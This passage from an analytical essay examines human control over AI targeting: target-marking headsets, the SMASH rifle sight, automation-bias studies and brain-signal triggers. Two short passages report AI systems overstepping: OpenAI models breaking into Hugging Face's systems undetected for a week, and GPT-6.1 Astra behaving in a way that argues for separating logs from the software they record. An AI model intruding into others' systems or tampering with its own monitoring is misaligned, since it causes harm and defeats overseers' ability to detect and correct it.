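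A machine's good record in one valley is weak evidence of how it will perform in a town, and a software update can make that record unreliable. The Cove argues that Australia should define when an updated or retrained targeting model needs a new legal review. Some AI companies already have a comparable check. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use of a model, and monitoring of everything the model does during a task.

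Logs let people check whether a machine did only what it was permitted to do. Devitt proposes that machines record their actions while out of contact and send the record when the link returns. For strikes based on AI recommendations, The Cove proposes keeping the model's name, its confidence score, the evidence people used to verify the target and any doubts about the training data. A drone that explodes destroys its log, so it has to transmit as much as possible beforehand. GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour is another reason to keep the recorder separate from the software it records.

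Taking authority back after an error depends on finding the error quickly. In 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know until a week later. OpenAI then paused the training of new models for two weeks, added monitoring and isolated its test environments more thoroughly. If an army took a week to find an error in a weapon that flies several missions a day, the weapon could repeat it many times. The army could remove a single careless soldier, but a fault in one drone's software is likely to exist in every drone that runs the same version, so it may have to ground all of them.

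Commanders will be reluctant to take authority back from a machine if nobody can still do the work by hand. Even crews who still have the skill may hesitate to use it. Devitt warns that people who get used to machines acting faster than they can follow may avoid stepping in when things are going badly, because they fear being blamed.

Regular practice is the obvious remedy, though it isn't clear how much is enough. Crews could fly some missions with the targeting software switched off, and instructors could insert faults without warning and time how long the crew takes to notice and recall the drones. Those times would help the captain decide how much to delegate. If a lieutenant needs 40 seconds to recognise a fault and stop an attack, a permission that allows only 15 seconds for a veto doesn't give the lieutenant enough time.

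## What does AI in a soldier's sight or display decide?

A soldier who wears an AI headset still pulls the trigger, but software can influence the shot. A headset can highlight some people in a street and not others, and some rifle sights control the exact moment of firing.

### From camera image to coloured box

Suppose a patrol enters a street wearing headsets designed to find armed people. The software first detects anything in the camera's view that resembles a person. It then classifies each figure with a label and a score, such as "armed, 0.84", and ranks the figures, perhaps by score or distance. It draws boxes around those that score above a threshold, up to a maximum number to avoid cluttering the view, and leaves everyone else unmarked.

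When the display draws no box around a man in a doorway, the soldier can't tell why. The software may have classified him as unarmed, which would be evidence that he is harmless. But he may also be unmarked for reasons that are not evidence of this. He may have scored 0.79 when the threshold was 0.80, five other figures may have used up the available boxes, or the software may have failed to detect him because he was half hidden behind a van.

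A box is also less informative than it looks, because its reliability depends on where the soldier is. As an invented example, suppose the software marks 90% of armed people and mistakenly marks 5% of unarmed ones.

| | Enemy trench | Market street |
|---|---|---|
| Armed people | 48 | 4 |
| Unarmed people | 2 | 96 |
| Armed people marked, on average | 43.2 | 3.6 |
| Unarmed people marked, on average | 0.1 | 4.8 |
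| Share of marks that are right | 99.8% | 43% |

When the software draws a box around someone to mark them as armed, a soldier in a trench can nearly always trust it. The same software, with the same error rates, will put most of its boxes around unarmed people in a market, because far fewer of the people there are armed.

A stricter threshold would make the marks in the market more reliable. If it wrongly marked 1% of unarmed people instead of 5%, but found only 70% of armed people, about three-quarters of the marks would be right. On average, though, it would leave more than one of the four armed people unmarked. Whoever sets the threshold chooses between these errors for the soldier, probably months earlier and without knowing which street the patrol will enter.

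Marks for friendly troops can mislead in a similar way. Displays commonly place these marks using positions that each soldier's equipment reports by radio. If one soldier's radio fails, the mark disappears, and a teammate used to seeing marks on friendly troops may mistake the unmarked soldier for an enemy.

How much this narrows the soldier's choice depends partly on the hardware. Through transparent glasses in daylight, a soldier can still see the other 90 or so people in the market. At night, or inside an armoured vehicle, the soldier may see only a camera image. Either way, a soldier under fire with three boxes in view will probably consider those three people first and may never get to a fourth, in which case the soldier is choosing whom to shoot from the software's shortlist.

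### Headsets and vehicles in late 2026

The US Army's main attempt to build such a display is Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC), a programme for a device that improves soldiers' communications and awareness of their surroundings. It succeeded the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), which Microsoft based on its HoloLens headset. Soldiers who tested early versions complained of headaches and nausea. Anduril later took over the contract from Microsoft. Bort (2025), in *Meta and Anduril work on mixed reality devices for the US military*, reported that Anduril planned to work with Meta to build headsets under the contract.

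In 2025 the Army selected two contractors for SBMC, Anduril and a startup called Rivet. Rivet makes rugged smart glasses. Its chief executive told Terrill (2026), in *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*, that the company had delivered its first 70 prototypes by October 2026. Anduril's EagleEye is a headset that resembles IVAS. Anduril advertises it as a way to put maps, teammates' positions and feeds from drones and other sensors into the wearer's view. Other companies are entering the market too. In October 2026 Terrill (2026) also reported, in *Twenty-Six Defense unveils new soldier-worn tech*, that Twenty-Six Defense, formerly Elbit America, had introduced a headset that combines night vision with augmented reality.

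Rivet originally intended its glasses to give infantry targeting and navigation information, and has since added uses such as mechanical work. Its chief executive, Dave Marra, also envisions a soldier commanding an AI agent that commands robots and drones. The glasses would then be the soldier's main source of information about what the agent was doing. If the agent's software left a robot's target off the display, the soldier would have no reason to object to that target.

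Vehicles have a version of the same technology, called aided target recognition. In 2019 the US Army asked industry for help with a system called ATLAS, which searches the view from a vehicle's sensors and shows the gunner pictures of possible targets. The gunner decides which one to engage. After news reports compared the system to a killer robot, the Army added a statement that it would follow Directive 3000.09.

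Software can mislead a vehicle gunner more easily than it can mislead an infantry soldier in transparent glasses. With the hatches closed, the gunner sees outside through cameras that show only part of the surroundings at a time, while the software may be searching a much wider area. To check what the software left out, the gunner would have to search that area again, which would use up the time the system was meant to save.

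### A rifle sight that times the shot

SMASH, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, is a computerised sight that fits on an ordinary rifle. It takes over a different part of the job from a headset, because it helps with the shot itself. It works roughly like this:

1. The soldier looks through the sight and finds a target.
2. The soldier presses a button to lock onto it, and the software follows it from frame to frame.
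3. The computer works out where the rifle has to point, allowing for distance and the target's movement.
4. The soldier squeezes the trigger, keeps it squeezed and moves the rifle towards the aiming point.
5. The computer holds back the shot until it predicts a hit, then lets the rifle fire.

If the soldier lets go of the trigger before the last step, the rifle does not fire. The soldier can also turn the lock off and fire the rifle normally.

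American forces are buying the sight mainly to shoot down small drones. Smart Shooter signed contracts with the US Army, Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps within 12 months, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Smart Shooter secures $150m. contract for SMASH 2000LE counter-drone systems*. sUAS News' *Smart Shooter Receives Follow-on U.S. Marine Corps Contract for SMASH 2000LE* (2026) reports that one of these was a $3.4 million follow-on order from the Marines, with options that could raise it to about $5.8 million. *Smart Shooter secures counter-UAS contract from JIATF-401* (Swagath, 2026) reports a much larger agreement with the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. That agreement caps orders at $150 million, and the Pentagon may spend far less.

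The German trade site hartpunkt's *Smartshooter erhält 150 Millionen US-Dollar Rahmenvertrag für SMASH-Feuerleitvisiere von den US-Streitkräften* (2026) describes the SMASH family of sights as improving the chance of a first-shot hit on still and moving targets, on the ground as well as in the air. The mechanism that times a shot at a drone can therefore also time one at a person.

An ordinary rifle fires almost as soon as the soldier decides to complete the trigger pull. With SMASH, squeezing the trigger lets the computer fire when the aim is right. The soldier chooses the target and the period in which the rifle may fire, and the computer sets the exact moment within that period.

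This leaves the soldier with a veto that lasts for an unpredictable time. Suppose the computer needs 1.5 seconds to get a good shot, and the soldier needs half a second to notice a change and release the trigger. If a child runs into the line of fire, the soldier can stop the shot during the first second but not during the last half-second. A soldier firing an ordinary rifle also reaches a point where it is too late to stop the shot, but knows when that point is coming. A SMASH user holding the trigger can't know whether the shot will come in a fifth of a second or in two seconds.

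The computer checks only whether a shot will probably hit the locked target, not whether the shot is still lawful. If a targeted fighter drops his weapon and raises his hands, the computer may fire sooner, because he has stopped moving and may be easier to hit. Video trackers can also jump from one object to another when the two cross, leaving a soldier who doesn't notice locked onto the wrong person.

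On the other hand, holding back bad shots probably protects bystanders, since a bullet that misses its target can hit someone else. Against a small drone, the case for letting the computer time the shot is strong, because the target is hard to hit, nobody is on board, and a soldier who changes their mind has usually lost nothing. Against people, the case depends on how often soldiers manage to release the trigger in time. An army could measure this on a range with targets that surrender or bystanders that appear while the soldier is squeezing the trigger, but nobody seems to have published such figures for SMASH.

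### The unmarked bomb

Since the 1990s, researchers have studied how marks in a display affect attention to everything else. *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) reports the best-documented early experiment, conducted for the US Army Research Laboratory. The participants were eight civilians and eight members of the Army's officer training corps or the National Guard. Each sat in a room whose walls showed hilly terrain and wore glasses that simulated a helmet-mounted display.

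Participants played a scout looking for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines. The display always cued the tanks, with an arrow that pointed towards the tank and turned into a marker once the tank came into view. It cued half of the mines and none of the soldiers, and the cues were never wrong.

On one trial in ten, the scene also contained a nuclear device within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The display never cued the device, but Yeh and colleagues had told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else. They also made it stand out from the terrain more than the other targets did.

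The display never made an error, and its cues made people much faster at finding the objects it marked. But the cues also made people more likely to miss the nuclear device, the most important object in the scene. Participants found it on 72% of trials when it was near an uncued soldier, but on only 53% when it was near a cued tank.

This may have happened because the cue narrowed people's attention to the tank, which is how Yeh and colleagues interpret it, or because it cut their search short. A trial ended once people had reported one target, so those who had to hunt for a camouflaged soldier looked around for longer and had more chances to come across the device. The design can't fully separate the two explanations, and it also compared tanks with soldiers, which look different. On a patrol, both would have the same result, since a soldier who shoots at the marked figure has stopped looking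 for the unmarked one.

The placement of the display's symbols also mattered. One version fixed them to the outside world, so the marker sat on top of the tank. The other kept them in one place on the screen. When the device was near an uncued soldier, participants found the device more often with the world-fixed version. But with that version they were slower and less accurate at telling friend from foe, which they judged by the direction the target faced. Yeh and colleagues couldn't fully explain this. They had warned beforehand that a marker might cover the details needed to identify a target, but this can't be the whole reason, because the uncued soldiers had no marker.

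*Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001) also tested unreliable cues. Sixteen military personnel piloted a simulated drone and searched for camouflaged targets, with cues that were right either every time or 75% of the time. The cues again helped people find expected targets and drew their attention away from unexpected ones, but both effects were smaller when the cues were less reliable. More realistic imagery made people rely more on reliable cues.

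As with other automated aids, better accuracy seems to make people less watchful. The experiment also shows that the effect isn't confined to civilians, though 16 people are too few to estimate its size among trained infantry.

### Following the arrow to the wrong target

More recent experiments use real headsets. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 56 psychology students wore a HoloLens 2, a commercial headset related to IVAS. They sat in a room with 48 objects made of toy blocks. On each trial, they studied a picture of one object for five seconds and then had to find it.

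The students searched without help or with one of three cues: an arrow pointing to the object, a small map showing its position, or a picture of it that stayed in view. The cue was always right for half the students and wrong on 17% of trials for the rest. On those trials, it indicated a similar object and the real one wasn't in the room. Warden and colleagues told the students in this second group that the cues might be wrong and that they could answer "not present".

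| | Correct answers when the cue was right | Correct answers when the cue was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% |
| Picture of the object | 80% | 43% |

Without any cue, the students were right about 65% of the time. The arrow was the best aid when it was right. When the cues were wrong, the arrow did worse than the other aid in the table, and the map did about as badly as the arrow. Students slowed down when a cue was wrong, so some probably sensed a problem, but most still chose the wrong object.

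The picture seems to have protected people because they had to search for themselves and could compare each object with it. An arrow brought them straight to one object, which they then had to check from memory. But searching with the picture was slower than searching with no aid.

Warden and colleagues use a simple model that makes the trade-off clear. If there are *n* objects, each takes *T* seconds to inspect, and confirming and reporting the answer takes *a* seconds, then:

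search time without a cue = *a* + *nT* ÷ 2

search time with a perfect arrow = *a* + *T*

Estimates from an earlier study put *a* at 4.6 seconds and *T* at 0.33. With 48 objects, this gives about 12.5 seconds without a cue and 4.9 with an arrow. The arrow saves those 7.6 seconds because the person no longer looks at the other objects. In a street, some of those objects might be children, ambulances or a second gunman.

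Even the unreliable arrow improved overall accuracy. If it is right on 10 of 12 trials, students get about 76% of all trials correct, compared with 65% unaided. An army could reasonably prefer to use it for that reason. But that average gives every error the same weight. In combat, failing to find a fighter is a very different mistake from shooting someone who only resembles one, and a wrong arrow makes shooting the wrong person more likely.

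The 13% is a rough figure, because each student saw only two wrong arrows. The wrong objects were also deliberately similar to the right ones, and the students had nothing at stake. A soldier might be more careful, but might also have less time. Warden and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with soldiers that had a similar result. Its cues for possible enemies were 85% reliable and appeared on either a handheld screen or a headset. The headset helped more than the handheld screen when the cue was right, and did more harm when the cue pointed at something that wasn't a target.

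Newer work gives weaker evidence that marks make people miss other things. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) reports three further experiments in which cues clearly helped people search large scenes but also biased them towards wrong targets. Combining two cues increased that bias slightly. However, people showed only a trend towards missing an unmarked, high-priority target. The effect may be smaller with modern headsets than it was in 1998, or it may depend on the scene. No published trial of SBMC or EagleEye seems to have measured it.

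### What control would require

The simplest safeguard is a button that removes everything the software has added to the view. It would help most in a vehicle or at night, when the soldier can see the scene only through the display. But the experiments suggest that access to the raw scene isn't enough, because the students could see every block with their own eyes and still followed the wrong arrow. When there is time, it might be better for the display to hold back its marks until the soldier has looked around. None of these experiments tested either design.

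Marks could also show uncertainty, for example with a dashed outline around a doubtful figure. The evidence for this is indirect, because neither the 2001 experiment nor the study by Warden and colleagues showed people a separate level of doubt for each target. The 2001 experiment varied how reliable the cues were overall. Warden and colleagues gave a general warning, but most students still followed a wrong arrow. The uncertainty shown would also have to fit the place where the display is used. In the market street in the table above, a figure marked "90% likely armed" is usually unarmed if that percentage comes from tests on trenches.

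Displays could mark protected people and objects, such as medics, ambulances, schools and children, as well as targets. This is likely to work, because Yeh and colleagues found that people detected marked mines much faster than unmarked ones. The nuclear device was easy to miss partly because no cue pointed to it. But Yeh and colleagues didn't test displays that mark both what to shoot and what to spare. Soldiers might come to treat anybody without a protective mark as a legitimate target, although the law requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt. An enemy could also paint a red cross on an ammunition truck so that the display marks it as protected.

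After a wrongful shooting, investigators would need a record of what the soldier saw. Video from the headset's camera wouldn't be enough, because it might not include the marks. The record should contain each box, its label and score, the threshold, and the software version. For a sight like SMASH, it should also show when the soldier locked the target, squeezed the trigger and released it, and when the shot was fired. Without these, investigators couldn't tell whether the soldier misjudged the target, followed a wrong mark, or tried to stop the shot too late. The record needs engineering tests more than psychological ones, mainly to check that it survives damage and matches what the display showed.

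Soldiers should also practise with the display switched off, and with instructors planting wrong marks and leaving real threats unmarked. The cadets at West Point made fewer automation-bias errors than civilians, which suggests that training may help. But the students with the HoloLens had only seven practice trials, so their results can't show what months of practice would do. None of the headset experiments compared people who had trained on wrong marks with people who hadn't.

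An army could test several of these measures by repeating the 1998 experiment with its own headset and soldiers. It would place an unmarked ambulance near a fighter, have the headset mark the fighter in half of the trials, and count how often soldiers noticed the ambulance. It would need about 100 trials with the mark and 100 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as 72% versus 53%, or more trials if each soldier did many of them. It could then repeat the test with a protective mark on the ambulance, or with soldiers who had trained on wrong marks.

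## Can a soldier control a weapon that fires on a brain signal?

A soldier using a computerised rifle sight can stop the shot by releasing the trigger, at least until the last fraction of a second. A brain-computer interface (BCI) could replace the trigger, and some military scientists like the idea because moving a finger takes time. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon Studies Weapons That Can Read Users’ Mind* describes Pentagon researchers who hoped that, if people could give orders faster, armies wouldn't have to choose between slowing their machines down and letting them fight unsupervised. Whether the soldier would still control the weapon depends mainly on which brain signal makes it fire.

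### From brain signal to command

Brain cells produce small electrical signals. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks them up with electrodes on the scalp, usually in a cap. This needs no surgery, but the skull weakens the signals. EEG also detects activity only near the surface of the brain (Cutter, 2015, *The Shape of Things to Come*). Electrodes placed directly on the brain record the timing of its activity more accurately, and electrodes inside the tissue are more precise still (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025, *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*).

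Suppose a soldier wants to fire by imagining pushing a button. In a calibration session, the soldier imagines the push whenever a cue appears and rests in between, while software learns to distinguish the brain activity in the two states. Later, the software continually estimates how closely new activity resembles the activity recorded during the imagined pushes, and the computer sends the command when that score passes a threshold. A lower threshold makes the system quicker to respond, but also more likely to respond when the soldier hasn't given a command. Because the score measures only this resemblance, the software can't identify a thought such as "shoot that man" in the signal.

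This is an active BCI, because the user produces the signal deliberately. A reactive BCI uses the brain's automatic response to something the user sees or hears. One such response is the P300, a change in voltage that typically appears about 300 milliseconds after a person sees something rare or relevant to their task. A passive BCI monitors states such as tiredness without the user doing anything.

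A reactive BCI detects a brain response that occurs before the user is aware of it, but the response isn't a reflex like a blink. *Consent in flux*, a paper on the ethics of BCIs, explains that reactive BCIs work through selective attention. A picture of a truck may evoke a strong response in someone looking for trucks and hardly any in someone counting people. Users therefore influence their responses by deciding what to look for, even though they don't decide on each response.

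### What military researchers have tested

In 2008 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called the Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System (CT2WS) to help troops spot distant threats. A 120-megapixel camera covers a 120-degree view, and software picks out images that might show a threat. A soldier in an EEG cap views about ten of these images per second, and a computer records which ones evoke a P300.

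DARPA's *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012) reports that the camera and software alone produced 810 false alarms per hour. When a soldier wore a cap that read brain signals to filter the alerts, there were five false alarms out of 2,304 "target events" per hour, and the system recognised 91% of targets. DARPA tested the system in desert, tropical and open terrain, but its announcement doesn't say how many people wore the cap or how long they could keep filtering alerts.

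These results are weak evidence of how well the same signal would work as a trigger. Military Embedded Systems' *DARPA surveillance system uses EEG for image filtering* explains that the system highlights images for further review, so a false alarm only leads to a second look. Noticing something unusual in a desert is also easier than judging whether a person is a lawful target. In a 2017 US Army study of rapidly presented images, participants had to respond to people carrying guns but not to people without them. The median error rates were between 5% and 12%, depending on the set-up.

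DARPA's next major attempt, the Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology programme (N3), aimed to build wearable devices about as precise as implants. DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019) announced funding for six teams. One planned to detect brain activity with light, and another with sensors for tiny magnetic fields. Most teams also wanted to send signals into the brain. DARPA hoped people would use the devices to control drone swarms and defend computer networks, so that commanders could "remain meaningfully involved in dynamic operations that unfold at rapid speed."

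The programme's technical goal was to read from and write to 16 separate channels within 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue in 50 milliseconds. DARPA's *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology* page now lists the programme as complete but does not report whether any team met its goals.

Implants have gone further. In an earlier DARPA experiment, a person who could not move their arms or legs flew a simulated aircraft through a neural interface. People with paralysis now use Neuralink implants to type, browse the web and play games. The review *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms* notes that these implants infer actions such as moving a cursor or clicking, and that most public information about them comes from company posts and trial registrations.

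As far as the public record shows, a weapon that fires on a brain signal is still hypothetical in 2026. In August 2025 Gielas, a researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge, wrote on an International Committee of the Red Cross blog that countries such as the United States and China were field-testing brain-computer interfaces, but she gave no example of one firing a weapon. Mantellassi and Madziwa say military neurotechnology is at an early stage of development and deployment.

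### Koecke's case against firing on an automatic response

Koecke (2025), in *Merging man and machine*, asks whether an army could lawfully fire a weapon with an active or a reactive BCI. In both of her examples, a soldier with a neural implant remotely controls a ground vehicle armed with a machine gun.

In Mode A, which is active, the soldier finds a target through the vehicle's camera and imagines pushing a button with the right hand. The computer recognises the signal and the gun fires.

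In Mode B, which is reactive, the soldier watches a rapid series of images of the vehicle's surroundings and looks for lawful targets. About 250 to 500 milliseconds after a target appears, the soldier's brain responds to it, and the gun fires on that response before the soldier is aware of having seen the target. The soldier can disconnect from the system at any time but can't stop that shot.

Koecke's argument runs as follows:

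1. The soldier's brain supplies the command, so a weapons review has to cover the soldier as part of the weapon system.
2. The system is lawful only if the soldier can use it in line with distinction and proportionality.
3. Mode A passes, because the soldier can hesitate, look again and hold fire, as with any remote-controlled gun.
4. In Mode B the soldier doesn't control the moment of the command, so something else has to ensure that the shots are lawful.
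5. Good results in tests are not enough to ensure this.
6. The soldier must therefore be on the loop, which here means supervising their own automatic responses and being able to veto them.
7. No veto is possible, because the response is the earliest sign of the decision and the gun fires before the soldier knows about it.
8. Mode B is therefore unlawful, wherever an army uses it.

The fifth step needs the most support. An army could put the soldier in a simulator, record which images triggered a response, and then ask the soldier to judge the same images consciously. If the responses nearly always matched the judgments, the soldier could predict that Mode B would fire only at lawful targets.

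Koecke replies that the law requires constant care to spare civilians, and that this duty continues after testing ends. Mode B relies on the same person as Mode A, so she thinks it can at best perform equally well. Letting that person decide consciously is an obvious precaution, and an army must take it unless military necessity makes it impracticable. She doesn't think the need for speed makes it impracticable. A ban would slow both sides equally, and an army can't use the pace of battle as an excuse if its own choice of weapons created that pace.

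For the sixth and seventh steps, she uses the elements of meaningful human control that Kwik collected. Soldiers can learn in simulations when their responses are reliable, which gives them awareness, and they can choose when to use the weapon. But they can't abort an attack that has begun. In Mode B there is no veto window, because the soldier learns about the decision only after the gun has acted on it.

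The usual labels for human control, such as "in the loop", fit this weapon badly, and Koecke says she uses them only by analogy. A supporter of Mode B could even claim that the soldier is in the loop, because the gun fires only after a human brain has picked out the target.

Her premise that Mode B can never do better than Mode A isn't certain, since a tired or frightened soldier might wrongly overrule a correct first response. But an army could use that response to flag an image for the soldier to examine, instead of letting it fire the gun. Her claim that a ban would slow both sides equally assumes that the enemy obeys it. Even so, an enemy's violations generally don't release an army from the rules that protect civilians.

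Koecke may also concede too much in her argument about speed, which assumes that the brain recognises targets much faster than any computer. Image-recognition software can now label a video frame in a few hundredths of a second, well before the brain's response appears. A military that cared only about speed would therefore have little reason to include a person. The person's advantage would have to be better judgment, and Mode B leaves out the conscious part of that judgment.

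Koecke acknowledges that other lawyers might consider precautions only when assessing a particular attack. An army could then lawfully develop and buy a Mode B weapon, though it would still have to take constant care when using it. Her article is one scholar's interpretation, and the law is far from settled. In September 2026, Lloyd and Lambert still described "profound gaps" in the laws that govern war and responsibility in *Neurotechnology & the law*.

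### Does a soldier have to think before firing?

The Swedish legal scholar Gregor Noll had rejected such weapons on broader grounds. His *Weaponising Neurotechnology* (2014) distinguishes perceiving something from recognising what it is. A fighter jet's missile-warning system needs only perception. It releases decoys if its sensor detects ultraviolet light from a missile's exhaust. Deciding whether a person in the street is a civilian or a fighter requires recognition, which means comparing what the soldier sees with a set of criteria. We assume this comparison happens in conscious reasoning, and ideally the soldier can later justify the decision in words.

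According to the abstract of the published version of *Weaponising neurotechnology*, applying the law of war presupposes cognition "embodied in one single human being and coupled to language." If that is right, a soldier can't apply the law through a weapon that bypasses consciousness. Noll thinks an army could solve this only by reviewing each decision, which would use up the time the weapon was supposed to save.

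Koecke answers that soldiers in the heat of combat don't deliberate about the law either. A soldier who turns a corner and sees a raised rifle may shoot at once, and the shot can still be lawful. She adds that proportionality leaves a fairly broad margin of judgment and depends on common sense and good faith.

This is a good reply to the claim that every lawful shot needs inner reflection, but it doesn't justify Mode B. The soldier at the corner has been watching the street, may know whether civilians have left, and may still hold fire after noticing that the rifle belongs to a friend. The soldier also shoots quickly because their own life is in danger. The operator in Mode B is somewhere else, so an extra second of thought may risk only the vehicle, unless the vehicle is protecting other troops.

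The brain's P300 response can show that an image stands out or resembles what the soldier is looking for, but not that an attack would be lawful. Koecke borrows an example from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, in which a man without a uniform fires a rifle near a platoon, killing a wolf that took one of his goats. He looks like an attacker, and his rifle could evoke a response within half a second, but the soldier might need to watch him for several seconds to see what he was shooting at. Proportionality is even harder to judge, because it may depend on who is behind a wall next to him, which the image doesn't show.

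### The last moment to change one's mind

Research on how people stop themselves from moving gives some support to Koecke's emphasis on a veto. When people decide for themselves when to move, EEG shows a slow change in voltage, called the readiness potential, that can start more than a second before the movement. In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested whether people can still cancel the movement after the readiness potential has started, an experiment described in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016).

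Ten people played a game against a computer by pressing a button on the floor. They won a point if they pressed it while a light was green and lost one if they pressed it after the light turned red. The computer first learned to recognise the brain activity that came before each person's movements. It then tried to predict each press and turn the light red in time to interrupt it. Sensors on the calf recorded when the leg began to move.

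People could cancel the button press if the red light came more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement began. If it came later, they couldn't avoid starting to move, although they sometimes stopped before pressing the button. *Probing for Intentions* cites an earlier experiment that used a different method and put this point of no return at about 130 milliseconds before the action.

People can therefore prepare to act and still change their minds. A weapon that fired on the readiness potential would sometimes fire when the soldier would have cancelled the shot. Engineers couldn't simply make it wait until the point of no return, because that point varies and may be impossible to identify in a single case. Blankertz and colleagues conclude that "no critical actions should be triggered in this way."

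Participants in the experiment pressed a button for points whenever they felt like it, whereas Mode B uses the brain's response to an image, so the experiment doesn't measure how long a soldier would have to veto a shot. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* also cites experiments suggesting that the readiness potential may not occur before more deliberate choices, which should include a decision to kill. The distinction between an early brain signal and a final decision still applies to Mode B.

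The time saved may be small, too. In a driving simulator, 18 people followed a car that sometimes braked suddenly. Blankertz and colleagues report that a system monitoring brain and muscle signals could have started braking about 130 milliseconds earlier than the drivers did. At 100 kilometres per hour, that shortens the stopping distance by about 3.7 metres, which could prevent a crash. But the supervisor with three seconds to stop a gun from firing at an incoming drone would gain only about 4% more time. Even in the car, acting on the early signal could be a mistake, because the driver might be about to swerve instead.

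### False alarms when targets are rare

A reactive BCI would also have trouble if most of the images contained no target. Suppose a soldier in Mode B watches 10,000 images, and 1% of them contain a target. The system detects 90% of the targets and responds by mistake to 5% of the other images.

| | Images | Signals to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Real target | 100 | 90 |
| No real target | 9,900 | 495 |
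| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

Only 90 of the 585 signals, about 15%, point to a real target. At ten images per second, the series takes about 17 minutes, so the gun would receive a signal to fire every 1.7 seconds on average. For 90% of the signals to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

Software could help by first removing most of the empty images, as it did in CT2WS. If 30% of the remaining images showed real targets, about 89% of the signals would be right. But the soldier could not respond to anything in the images the software removed.

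Another remedy is to show each image twice and fire only if both showings evoke a response. If the errors were independent, the system would catch 81% of the targets and respond falsely to 0.25% of the other images, so about 77% of the signals would be right. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a man with a spade who looks like he's carrying a rifle the first time may well look that way the second time. Blankertz and colleagues say BCIs often have to combine several readings because a single one is too unreliable, but this takes more time.

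Mode A has a related problem, even though the soldier examines the target consciously. The decoder has to monitor the brain continuously, and the soldier isn't giving a command for nearly all of that time. If the decoder made one decision per second and wrongly detected an imagined push once in a thousand decisions, the gun would fire an average of 3.6 times an hour without an order. These numbers are invented too, but they show why 99.9% accuracy could be far too low for a trigger, since a shot can't be undone the way a paralysed person can undo most wrong clicks on a computer.

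A soldier who is still deciding whether to fire may also imagine firing, and the decoder might not distinguish this from a command. Koecke's finding that Mode A is lawful therefore depends on a decoder that almost never makes these mistakes. An army could add a physical safety switch or require a second, different signal to confirm the first. But a soldier with a hand free for the switch could use that hand to pull a trigger. In 2016, Blankertz and colleagues didn't consider direct control of computer applications a realistic use of BCIs for healthy people. Unless the decoder has since become about as reliable as a finger, there is little reason to use it to fire a gun.

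### What if the weapon waited?

The most obvious fix for Mode B is a delay. Suppose the system detects a brain response 0.4 seconds after an image appears. It would then freeze the image, mark the target, and fire 1.5 seconds later unless the soldier cancels.

This might meet Koecke's standard on paper, since Mode B failed because it had no veto. But the shot would come 1.9 seconds after the image appeared. A soldier who saw the same frozen image and pulled a trigger might be just as fast, so the speed advantage could disappear, as Noll predicted. A 0.3-second delay would preserve more of that advantage but give the soldier too little time to notice the mark, understand it and cancel the shot.

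False alarms make the delay even less attractive. In the illustration, the soldier would have to cancel 495 wrong shots in 17 minutes. Even if the soldier failed to cancel only one in 20, the gun would fire about 25 wrong shots along with the 90 right ones.

It would be safer for the gun to fire only if the soldier approved the shot. The soldier's automatic responses would flag images worth examining, and the soldier would then consciously decide about each one. CT2WS worked in essentially this way, but without a gun. This design would keep the main benefit DARPA demonstrated, faster searching. Automation bias could still be a problem, though, and soldiers might trust a flag even more if they knew it came from their own brain.

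### Could a brain signal stop a bad strike?

A BCI could also help a person supervise weapons that fire by themselves. Enemark (2025), in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, considers armed drones that fly alongside a crewed fighter jet. The US Air Force has envisaged up to five per jet. The pilot would give them general instructions and step in when necessary. If a drone's software mistook an airliner for an enemy aircraft, a pilot with a BCI might override it sooner, because the brain reacts before the hand moves.

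Enemark thinks two moral drawbacks outweigh this benefit. One is the danger to captured pilots who have surgical implants. Captured pilots are normally no longer lawful targets, but an enemy might reasonably fear that a pilot's implant could still call in a drone. The enemy might then kill the pilot or remove the implant by force. Pilots without implants would be in danger too if their captors suspected them of having one.

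Pilots could also lose some of their moral agency, meaning their ability to judge and act for themselves. Enemark imagines a two-way BCI through which the drone's software sends information directly into the pilot's brain. If the pilot came to experience the software's conclusions as their own thoughts, it would no longer make sense to speak of overriding them. The BCI would then increase the pilot's excessive trust in AI instead of helping to correct it. Enemark therefore wants armies to keep requiring drones that people can control without a BCI.

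This goes against a 2020 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, which suggested that BCIs might become the only way for people to keep pace with machines in war. Neither side has much evidence, because nobody has tested pilots with such a system in combat. Enemark's first drawback doesn't apply to a headset that captors can take off, and the second applies mainly to devices that send information into the brain.

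The benefit is doubtful too. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment with four simulated drones, most of the time the drones spent waiting came from problems that operators hadn't noticed. A BCI that saves a tenth of a second after a pilot notices a mistake doesn't help if the pilot misses the mistake while attending to another drone.

Gielas sees more promise in passive BCIs, which monitor the user. A passive BCI could detect that one soldier is overloaded and pass a decision to another who is under less stress. She also suggests that a record of a soldier's stress and workload could help investigators judge whether an action was deliberate. Such records would give armies access to very private information, and signs of stress don't show what the soldier intended.

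Passing the decision to another person preserves human control much better than passing it to a machine. Enemark cites a report that Britain's planned Tempest fighter would monitor the pilot's brain signals and let AI take over if the pilot became overwhelmed or lost consciousness. Letting AI fly the aircraft makes sense, since it might otherwise crash. But if AI also took over the weapons, the pilot would lose the veto just when the situation was most confusing.

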